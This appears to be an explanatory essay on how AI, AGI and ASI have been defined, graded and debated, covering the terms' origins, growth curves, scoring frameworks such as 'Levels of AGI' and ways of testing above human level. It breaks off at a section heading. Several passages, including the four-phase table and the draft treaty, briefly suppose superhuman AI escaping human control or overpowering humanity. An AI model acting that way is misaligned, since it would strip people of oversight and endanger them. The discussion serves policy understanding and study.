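# AI, AGI and ASI as Stages of Progress, and the Dispute over How Fast AI Grows

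## What AI, AGI and ASI mean, and the shapes growth can take

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that requires intelligence when people do it, such as playing chess or translating a letter. Writers who explain AI's progress to the public or to lawmakers often divide it into three stages. The first is today's AI. The second is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. The third is artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains.

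People who use these tiers usually also have an expectation about how fast AI will progress. Some expect each advance to be larger than the last, while others expect AI to keep changing the world at roughly its present pace. The two groups often look at the same systems and news.

### One example of each tier

Narrow AI does one kind of task. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero can beat any human at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, as Sexton (2025) notes in *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way. But AlphaZero cannot book a train ticket. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* similarly describes the models that steer self-driving cars as intelligent only within their own domain.

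AGI would be a single system that could work as a bookkeeper, then in a legal department, then as a warehouse manager, and do each job about as well as a capable person. People disagree about whether any existing system already qualifies. ASI, which nobody has built, would make better discoveries than the best physicists and also negotiate better than the best diplomats.

Many systems in the lowest tier are already fairly general, so "narrow" is an imprecise label for it. Today's chatbots, for example, write code, summarise contracts and translate. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review covering 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, recommends the terms "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI system" for many policy uses, partly because some versions of these increasingly general systems already exist.

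### Where the terms came from

Popular accounts disagree about who coined these terms, and some change what the terms mean. The original texts resolve most of these discrepancies.

The idea of a machine that outthinks people is older than any of the three labels. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces it to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than we do. Sexton credits I. J. Good, also a British mathematician, with first hypothesizing an AI "singularity" in 1965, and History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* gives the same year. But Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the core of the idea to something Good wrote in 1959.

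The definition still comes from Good (1965), who described a machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine could also design better machines, which is the starting point of the later argument for an intelligence explosion. In his most famous line, Good called it the last invention humanity would have to produce, on the condition that the machine was willing to explain how people could control it. History of Information leaves out this condition, but Vinge quotes it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

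Good's ultraintelligent machine is close to what people now call ASI. His definition has no middle stage.

The philosopher John Searle drew the next distinction, between strong and weak AI, to ask whether a computer could have a mind, not to mark stages of progress. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) describes weak AI as the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and strong AI as the view that a computer with the right program is a mind and literally understands things. He argued against the strong view with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols. He gets so good that people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. In Searle's argument, a machine may perform as well as any human and still lack understanding, so no gain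 in performance could by itself turn weak AI into strong AI.

Later writers used "strong AI" in a different sense. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that the futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what people now call AGI, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel gives this as one reason for wanting a new term. He slightly misstates Searle's original meaning, though, describing strong AI as Searle's hypothesis that we should credit a system with a mind if it behaves as if it has one. In the 1980 text, strong AI is a claim about programs, and Searle's purpose was to refute it.

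The term "artificial general intelligence" has two separate origins. The earlier one known to Goertzel is *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which argues that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. Gubrud, who was at the University of Maryland, prepared the paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, which may explain why AI researchers overlooked it. He defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass" the human brain in how complex and how fast they are. They must also be able to reason with general knowledge and to take on essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. Under this definition, a system does not have to be conscious or built like a brain, as long as it can replace a person in tasks such as running a mine or planning a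 battle.

The second origin is a book title. In about 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a volume on AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond", and they feared that their working title, "Real AI", would be too controversial. Goertzel asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the name but used it, and he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later, when someone pointed him to it. Accounts that credit either Legg or Gubrud are therefore partly right. The date of the book is less certain. Goertzel gives 2005, while IBM says he popularised the term in 2007. By early that year, Goertzel (2007) was placing AGI research between work on narrow AI and the mathematics of "totally general" AI. He has since called the "general" in the name problematic,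 because every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its standard definition in Bostrom (1997), *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. It means an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all areas, from scientific creativity to wisdom and social skills. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not single intellects. Bostrom notes that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Some writers date the paper to 1998, when a journal published it, but the definition already appears in a version dated 10 December 1997. Bostrom (1998), *FAQ*, from August 1998, mentions a distinction between "weak" and "strong" superintelligence. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses the subject at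 length.

### How the terms became a sequence

None of these authors set out to define AGI as a middle stage between AI and ASI. Gubrud's phrase "rival or surpass" sets a minimum for AGI but no maximum, so a superintelligent machine would count as AGI too. Goertzel's "human level and beyond" does the same. Gubrud also thought that real AI systems would develop through varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". If he was right, there may never be a period in which AI matches people, and we might be able to identify AGI as a distinct stage only in hindsight, or not at all.

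The idea of a sequence came from researchers who asked what would follow human-level AI. Bostrom's 1997 paper already describes two steps and discusses how quickly the second would come after the first. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described human-level AI leading "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. The three-tier picture labels the first step AGI and the second ASI, and places existing AI below them.

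Sexton's memo of May 2025 applies this picture to policy. He defines AGI as the first AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. Because it will be as smart as any human, he argues, it will know how to improve itself at least as well as humans do, and so it "will quickly lead" to ASI. He then tells lawmakers that superintelligence is risky to build, that letting China build it first is riskier, and that the United States should keep its lead. Much of the urgency of this advice depends on the step from AGI to ASI being short.

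Yet parts of the memo fit the staircase poorly. Sexton grants that experts disagree about what qualifies as AGI and that it may never come. He reproduces a DeepMind framework with five levels, while the popular picture has three. He also calls AlphaZero a "narrow superintelligence", along with AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts how proteins fold. Both exceed human ability at their own task but have no general ability, so they would belong on the bottom and top steps at once. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem by requiring superiority in practically every field, but then "superintelligence" has two meanings in the same debate. The word gained another use in September 2026, when President Trump tried to rebrand AI as a whole with the term, as Croxton (2026) reported in *'Super Intelligence'*.

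*Concepts in advanced AI governance* notes that writers use "strong AI", "AGI" and "human-level AI" inconsistently and interchangeably, and that "AGI" has partly displaced "strong AI" in recent years. The review also warns that talk of future forms of AI can make them sound inevitable, which shifts discussion from whether to build them to how to cope with them. Presenting AI, AGI and ASI as successive steps seems especially likely to have this effect, since a reader who accepts the first step is more likely to expect the others.

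### Linear, exponential and S-curve growth

The tiers describe levels AI might reach, and how soon it reaches them depends on the shape of its growth. Most of the dispute is about three possible shapes.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the amount added keeps rising while the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double, stays fixed. An S-curve looks exponential at first and then flattens as it nears a ceiling. In the table all three start at 1. The linear quantity gains 1 per period, the exponential one doubles, and the S-curve begins by almost doubling but has a ceiling of 100. (It is a logistic curve, with the value 100 / (1 + 99 × 2⁻ᵗ) after *t* periods.)

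| Periods elapsed | Linear | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 39 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 72 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 91 |

After one period, nobody could tell the three curves apart. After three, linear growth is easy to distinguish from the other two, but the exponential and the S-curve differ by only about 6 percent, which is less than the error in many measurements. By the tenth period, the exponential is eleven times the S-curve. The S-curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling, here between the sixth and seventh periods, so an observer tracking the gains will see the largest ones just before they start to shrink.

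Computer hardware is the usual real-world case. In the version of Moore's law that Bostrom used in 1997, processor speed doubles every eighteen months, though he added that the latest figures pointed to twelve. Over ten years, an eighteen-month doubling time multiplies speed by about 100 and a twelve-month one by about 1,000. Bostrom also conceded that it was unclear what the law covered, since Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, had originally measured the density of circuits on a chip, not their speed.

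Bostrom was sure that the doubling would stop eventually. Physics limits how much information a given volume can hold, and even a civilisation spreading through space at close to the speed of light would gain volume only in proportion to the cube of the time elapsed, which any exponential eventually exceeds. He thought the law would stop being useful for forecasting well before then, and he trusted it for about fifteen years. But the trend had already continued from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits, even though each technology had its limits. A limit on one method therefore does not prove that the overall trend is about to end.

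The shape of growth affects how much the definitions matter. Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If computing power doubled every twelve months, the fastest supercomputers would reach the low figure in 2004 and the high one in about 2015. If it doubled every eighteen months, the dates were 2008 and 2024. The thousandfold difference between the estimates moved the date by only eleven to sixteen years. Under linear growth from near zero, a thousand times more computing power takes about a thousand times as long to reach. The exact definition of AGI therefore matters much more to someone who expects linear growth than to someone who expects exponential growth. Computing power is only one ingredient, and Bostrom stressed that superintelligence would also need the right software.

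### Two views of the future and three questions

On the exponential view, AI capability grows by a constant factor in each period, so each step is larger than the last. People who hold this view expect more change in the next few years than in the past few, and they are little reassured by the limits of present systems.

On the steady-state view, AI keeps changing the world at about the present pace, without compounding. People who hold this view can accept that AI systems improve every year and still plan for a decade in which work, schools and government adapt about as fast as they do now.

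A law can assume one of these views of growth without anyone having chosen it. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", and first set the limit at 195 million theoretical operations per second. A fixed limit suited a world in which computers barely got faster. According to *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, it needed six updates within a decade because chips kept improving.

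Can anyone define the tiers well enough for two observers to agree that AI has passed from one to the next? Which growth view better fits what AI systems have done so far? Do the tiers and growth views change which policies people want, or do people choose the tier and growth view that support the policies they already want?

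## How AGI and ASI have been defined and graded

Two observers can agree that a system is AGI only if they agree on what to measure, which people to compare the system with, and how well it must do. Analyzing definitions can show where people disagree on these points and which points a definition leaves open, but not how capable a particular system is.

### Work, cognitive tasks, learning and task length

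OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", see two strengths in this definition. It concerns what a system can do rather than how it works internally, and economic value gives testers something to measure. But some intelligent behaviour, such as making art or reading another person's feelings, has no clear price. Laws or public opinion may also keep a capable system out of a job, and a test that counts only the value produced would then miss the capability. It is also unclear whether "work" includes manual labour, which would require a robot body. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in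 2021.

Profit is a cruder economic measure. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI system could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rejects economic measures because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also earn billions.

According to Morris and colleagues, most definitions of AGI concern cognitive tasks, meaning tasks that need no body. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which leaves open which tasks and which people. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the system with a well-educated adult. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the median human, and Morris and colleagues use adults who already have the skill in question. The choice greatly affects how hard the standard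 is to meet. If the task is to translate a Portuguese contract into English, almost any translation beats the median human's, because the median human reads no Portuguese, but the median professional translator is much harder to beat. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people chosen at random.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig put breadth first, arguing in 2023 that the best chatbots were already AGI because they could discuss a wide range of topics in several languages and pick up new tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if the system's code and mathematics are unreliable. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus instead proposed five tests: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen (which again requires a robot), write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines,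 and turn a mathematical proof from ordinary language into symbols. A system that fails some of these tests may well fall short of AGI, but it is much less clear that passing all five would be enough.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that tests of skill do not measure intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. If one program needs ten million practice games to reach a certain strength at chess and another needs a hundred, they score the same on a skill test, but the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

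ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, applies this idea in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that testers count the actions a system takes to complete each level and compare the number with a human baseline. They could not judge how efficiently the system had learned from completed levels alone. The count measures experience, not computing, so a system can calculate at length between moves without losing marks.

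In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested grading AGI by time. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI would recognise objects in pictures, a one-minute AGI would answer questions about a short text, and a one-month AGI would have to manage large projects. This removes the need for a single threshold, and it fits the observation that AI systems often do well on short tasks but fail at long ones. However, "most cognitive tasks" is as vague here as in other definitions, and the same system could meet the one-day standard at programming but only the one-minute standard at following a film.

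### The "Levels of AGI" scheme

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should describe what a system can do, not how it does it, so AGI need not be conscious or think as people do. It should require both breadth and skill. It should cover cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but should not demand physical tasks. A capable system should qualify even if no one has deployed it. The tests should resemble tasks people value in real life, even if such tests are hard to score automatically. Finally, the definition should set out stages of progress, as the standard levels of driving automation do, instead of a single endpoint.

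These principles exclude several rival definitions, including Searle's strong AI, because it depends on whether a machine understands, and the kitchen test, because it requires a physical task. They also exclude any definition that counts jobs actually replaced, because that depends on deployment.

The result is a level scheme with two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it does that well. Morris and colleagues gave the examples below in 2023 and called their placement approximate.

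| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
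| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet; this would be ASI |

Morris and colleagues later renamed the fourth level, which was originally "Virtuoso". A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, though it may be far better on some. In September 2023 the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so their overall grade was Emerging AGI. According to Todd, the paper's 2025 update did not change that grade.

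The scheme makes some disagreements easier to see. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's charter definition at Exceptional AGI and Legg's at Competent AGI, so two people who announce "AGI" may mean systems two levels apart. Even authors who use the scheme can change where a level sits. Genewein and colleagues describe their own definition of AGI as "Competent" in this sense, but they set it at the level of the median person today. For a task like the Portuguese contract, that is a much lower bar than the median translator.

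Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks make a system general and what share of them it must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 percent, since people count as generally intelligent despite their gaps. They also want testers to keep adding new tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do. It is therefore easier to show that a system has not reached a level than that it has, because a tester only needs to find things that people can typically do and the system cannot.

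Autonomy has a separate scale, with six levels of its own. At level 0 people do everything. At level 1 AI is a tool, like a grammar checker, and at level 2 it is a consultant that helps when someone asks, for example by summarising documents. Level 3 is a collaborator on equal terms. At level 4 the AI leads and people guide it, and at level 5 it is an agent that works on its own. Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability "unlocks" more autonomy without requiring it, so the owner of a very capable system can still choose to use it as a tool. In OpenAI's charter, by contrast, autonomy is part of what makes a system AGI. (The scale has its own trap for readers: its fourth level is called "Expert", and so is the third level of performance.)

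Keeping the scales separate helps people assess risk. Morris and colleagues expect mass job losses to become a concern around Expert AGI, and most worries about human extinction to arise at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. A more capable system also makes fewer plain mistakes, so some risks fall as others grow. Both kinds of risk depend partly on how much freedom people give the system.

### OpenAI's five levels

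In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had drawn up its own scheme and shown it to employees. It had five levels: chatbots, which hold conversations; "reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools; agents, which act on a user's behalf for days; innovators, which help invent things; and organisations, which do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI's executives believed the company was at the first level and close to the second.

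The levels probably spread because they are easy to picture. Each describes a different kind of activity, and systems may not master them in this order. A system can act for days while reasoning badly, or help with an invention but be unable to run an errand. The levels are better understood as a product plan than as a way to measure progress. The scheme as Bloomberg described it had no percentiles or pass marks, and none of the five levels was labelled AGI.

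### Scores on ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, went furthest towards measuring AGI. They define it as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. They use Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory to decide which abilities to include. Psychologists developed this classification of human mental abilities over decades by giving people many different tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

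The framework has ten abilities worth 10 points each, so a system with 100 points is an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
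| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile is uneven, with some abilities at or near full marks and others near zero. GPT-5 earned every point in mathematics but could not reliably recall the name of a new colleague a user had mentioned the day before. Developers work around such gaps by letting a model reread very long documents, because it cannot remember them, and by attaching a search engine, because its own recall is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make systems seem more general than they are. Someone who only cares whether the job gets done may disagree, since people also keep diaries and look things up.

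In August 2026, the project page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both of which newer models had replaced. In 2025 they thought a score of 100 unlikely within a year, but without newer scores from them, nobody can check that forecast by their own method. Others could apply the framework, because it describes tasks and does not depend on a fixed set of questions, but graders use their own judgement and may reach different totals.

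*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, gives the approach based on human psychology a high mark for breadth because its ten abilities were fixed in advance. This prevents a company from dropping an ability its model lacks after seeing the results. The paper also finds the definition ambiguous about whether a system counts as having an ability that it shows only when someone prompts it.

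A more basic objection is that tests built for people may measure something else in a machine. A person who can recite digits backwards probably has a good working memory in general, but the two may not go together in AI systems. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a case in which researchers ranked language models by their scores on human psychological questionnaires and then by their behaviour on matching practical tasks. The two rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. The table above is therefore good evidence of how GPT-4 and GPT-5 did on these tasks, but much weaker evidence of how they would do in a job.

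### How the scoring rule can decide the verdict

Even with perfect tests, someone has to decide how to combine ten scores into one answer. Suppose the bar for AGI is 90 percent of the human level, and a system scores 100 percent on nine abilities and 10 percent on the tenth.

| Rule | Overall score | Passes a bar of 90? | Tenth score needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 91 | Yes | 0 |
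| Geometric mean | about 79 | No | 35 |
| Harmonic mean | about 53 | No | 47 |
| Minimum | 10 | No | 90 |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, which here gives 100^0.9 × 10^0.1, or about 79. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, so low scores reduce it more than they reduce the geometric mean. The minimum is the lowest score. Every row describes the same system. Under the arithmetic mean, that system would pass even if it lacked the tenth ability.

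The right rule depends on whether a strength can make up for a weakness. The arithmetic mean seems fair if the tenth ability is judging musical rhythm, which most work doesn't require, but the minimum is more accurate if it is remembering what happened yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, but they warn that a system with a total of 90 and a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

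*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) treats the rules in the table as cases of one formula. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the formula is ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*). Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* approaches −∞. Fourati's measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 7 percent and GPT-5 24 percent, far below their arithmetic means.

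Fourati argues that his figures are more realistic because they are closer to the two models' scores on hard reasoning benchmarks. But he compared only two models with a few benchmarks, and other benchmarks would have given different matches. A bigger problem is that GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage, and a geometric mean is 0 if any score is 0. Fourati reports 16 percent because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, 10⁻⁶. If he had used 1 percent instead, the result would have been about 39 percent. Raising memory storage from 0 to 30, as he does for an imaginary successor to GPT-5, would add three points to the arithmetic mean but lift the true geometric mean from 0 to about 54, so a small advance in memory could look like slow progress or a sudden leap, depending on which mean is used.

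Some researchers require minimum scores for each level. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) places a system at a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities, and its score in each family is its worst result across several sets of tests. The level called AGI also requires sustained self-improvement without human help. Sexton argued that AGI would soon learn to improve itself, but under this definition a system must already be able to do so to count as AGI.

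### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) set out to supply the tests that the company's earlier "Levels of AGI" had left for later. It lists ten faculties, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but not the same ten. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Speed is not on the list, although Burnell and colleagues would measure it alongside the ten. GPT-5's poor mark for speed would therefore not change its profile here, although it would lower its total under the Hendrycks framework.

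The proposed protocol begins with a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Testers keep the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party checks the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions as the system. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is a less demanding comparison than the skilled adults used in "Levels of AGI". Testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty and publish the ten percentages as a profile.

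Burnell and colleagues do not combine the percentages into a total, so they avoid choosing an averaging rule. But an overall verdict still needs a rule for combining the scores, and theirs is in effect the minimum rule again, with the bar at the 50th percentile. They describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real settings, and one below the median on even a single faculty as having a significant weakness.

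Tools also complicate comparisons between AI systems and people. People usually take memory tests without the internet, but many AI systems have built-in search, and looking up the date of a battle doesn't demonstrate memory. If the tools are removed, the test measures a system that nobody uses. Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system and giving the human sample the same tools. They add that the intelligence people attribute to a model will then depend partly on the software around it.

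They have not yet scored any real system and illustrate the profiles with three imaginary systems. They consider existing tests too weak for a reliable assessment, with large gaps in coverage of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They say they are working with academics to fill these gaps.

### Defining superintelligence

Definitions of AGI can use people as an example, but there is no example of ASI. Definitions of ASI differ mainly in how far above people they place it.

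Bostrom's 1997 definition compared superintelligence with the best human brains. His 2014 book defines it slightly more loosely, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human mental performance in nearly every field that matters to us. *AI as IA* (2025) notes that Bostrom takes no position on how such an intellect would work or whether it would be conscious, and that he allows for a separate "domain-specific" kind that is superhuman in only one field. Hendrycks and colleagues adopt the 2014 wording almost unchanged. "Levels of AGI" requires ASI to outperform every human at a wide range of tasks, but not by any particular margin.

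Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a much higher standard for ASI, which must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and they require ASI to do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people who could use any technology could build an ASI to solve the problem, and then no machine would ever count as superhuman. Ngo similarly extended his time scale by adding the number of experts, and he suggested that a superintelligence would have to beat roughly all of humanity working together for a year. A system that outperformed every individual on Earth could be an ASI under Morris and colleagues' definition but fall well short of both these standards.

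The most ambitious attempt to put intelligence into mathematics comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both of whom are among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), they compared more than 70 earlier definitions and in 2007 settled on this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formula is

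Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning a world with its own rules and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count more. An environment that takes ten extra bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much (2⁻¹⁰ = 1/1,024).

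Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent, obtains the highest possible score by definition, but no computer can run it, and better and better systems can only approach its score. No procedure can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out an exact score for a real system. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is preferable, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal as a basis for the definition. The doubt matters in practice because a short description does not make an environment important, and many of the problems people care about most are messy.

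Genewein and colleagues build on this score but do not use it to set a threshold. They describe their use of it as "not literal" and take from it the idea of intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at the far end. They argue that ASI only has to lie well above AGI on this continuum, and that nobody needs to fix the exact point where either begins. That is reasonable in a study of how AI might develop after AGI, but it does not help two observers decide whether a given system has reached AGI or ASI, and the paper's definitions of both remain informal.

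*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) offers a formula that testers could apply. For each family of tasks, they divide the system's average lead over a group of human experts by the standard error, a measure of how much that average could vary by chance. A result of 2 or more counts as superhuman in that family. A superintelligence must reach this threshold in every family and also keep improving itself. But the standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so a system with a small lead can pass if it is tested on enough tasks. Suppose a system leads by 1 point out of 100, and its lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 1 and the result is 1, so the system fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.5 and the result is 2, so the same system passes. Passing shows that the lead is unlikely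 to be due to chance, but the lead may still be too small to meet Bostrom's requirement that a superintelligence "greatly exceeds" human performance.

### Testing above the human level

A percentile scale stops at 100, so it cannot distinguish a system that narrowly beats the best human from one that is a thousand times better. It is also hard to establish that a system has reached the top of the scale. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the best score in the human sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. If a system outscores all of 1,000 people chosen at random, then by a standard statistical rule the tester can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 0.3 percent of the population would beat it, which is up to 15 million people among five billion adults.

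Some superhuman skills are easy to confirm. A chess program wins its games, and biologists can compare a predicted protein structure with one measured in the laboratory. Mathematicians can check a proof they could not have found. But many of the tasks in Bostrom's definition, such as wise judgement or long-term strategy, cannot be checked this way, and a human judge may not be able to tell a brilliant plan from a plausible bad one. Morris and colleagues add that ASI might do things no human can do, such as communicate with animals, so there would be no human score to compare it with.

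The group-of-experts standard also cannot be tested directly, because nobody can assemble tens of thousands of experts for ten years, take away every tool invented since 2010, and repeat this for each task. Genewein and colleagues mention an alternative under which a system is an ASI if it does virtually as well alone as with help from a large group of people. Testers could in principle try this by adding experts and seeing whether the results improve, but they would still have to decide which experts to add and how long to wait. Genewein and colleagues prefer their original definition because the alternative could set the bar even higher.

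ASI can also be defined by the harm it could do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, defines ASI as AI with cognitive abilities so far above ours that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because inspectors could not safely test for that ability, the treaty would require its parties to assume that any developer who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build ASI.

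## Arguments for and against dividing AI progress into stages

A stage can help people plan even if nobody can say exactly where it begins. The claims that AGI and ASI help in this way, or that they mostly mislead, rest largely on argument. Argument can establish whether the idea of stages is coherent and what follows from it, but not how often the idea changes lawmakers' minds.

### A shared vocabulary

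Stages give people without technical training a simple way to discuss AI. Glenn's (2026) slides for former presidents of the United Nations General Assembly, *Artificial General Intelligence*, show narrow AI, AGI and ASI as three forms of AI, with a marker that reads "We are here now". But the slides also divide AGI itself into three stages, which suggests that the term covers too wide a range of systems.

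*Four Phases of AGI*, an essay for policymakers, replaces the single term "AGI" with four phases. Definitions of AGI often set no upper limit, so people use the term for very different systems. One person says that AGI is already here, another worries that it will take jobs, and a third expects it to overpower humanity. All three may be right about the systems they have in mind.

| Phase | What the systems can do | Main risks | View of someone who expects progress to end there |
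|---|---|---|---|
| Below-human AGI | Many tasks, mostly below the human level, like early chatbots | Bias, false information, help with fraud | The faults of existing systems deserve most attention |
| Human-level AGI | A wide range of the valuable tasks people do | Job losses, dependence on AI, concentrated power | Lost jobs are the worst case |
| Moderately superhuman AGI | Things no known person could do | Loss of control, though people might regain it | We can control AI as we control corporations |
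| Superintelligent AGI | Defeat humanity in a struggle for power | Domination by means nobody can predict | AI must share human aims before anyone deploys it |

The usual split between AGI and ASI leaves out early chatbots and moderately superhuman systems. The moderately superhuman stage could be long. Large companies and governments employ up to tens of millions of people, so a system that outperforms one person may still be far from outperforming a whole society. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil forecast that computers would match one human brain in 2023 and all human brains in 2050, a gap of 27 years even with the exponential growth he expected. Sexton's quick transition from AGI to ASI therefore requires either much faster doubling than Kurzweil assumed or AI that speeds up its own development.

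Clearer terms would remove only some of the disagreement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk, even when they use the same definition. Language models drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and researchers checked it.

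### Agreement between governments, and time to prepare

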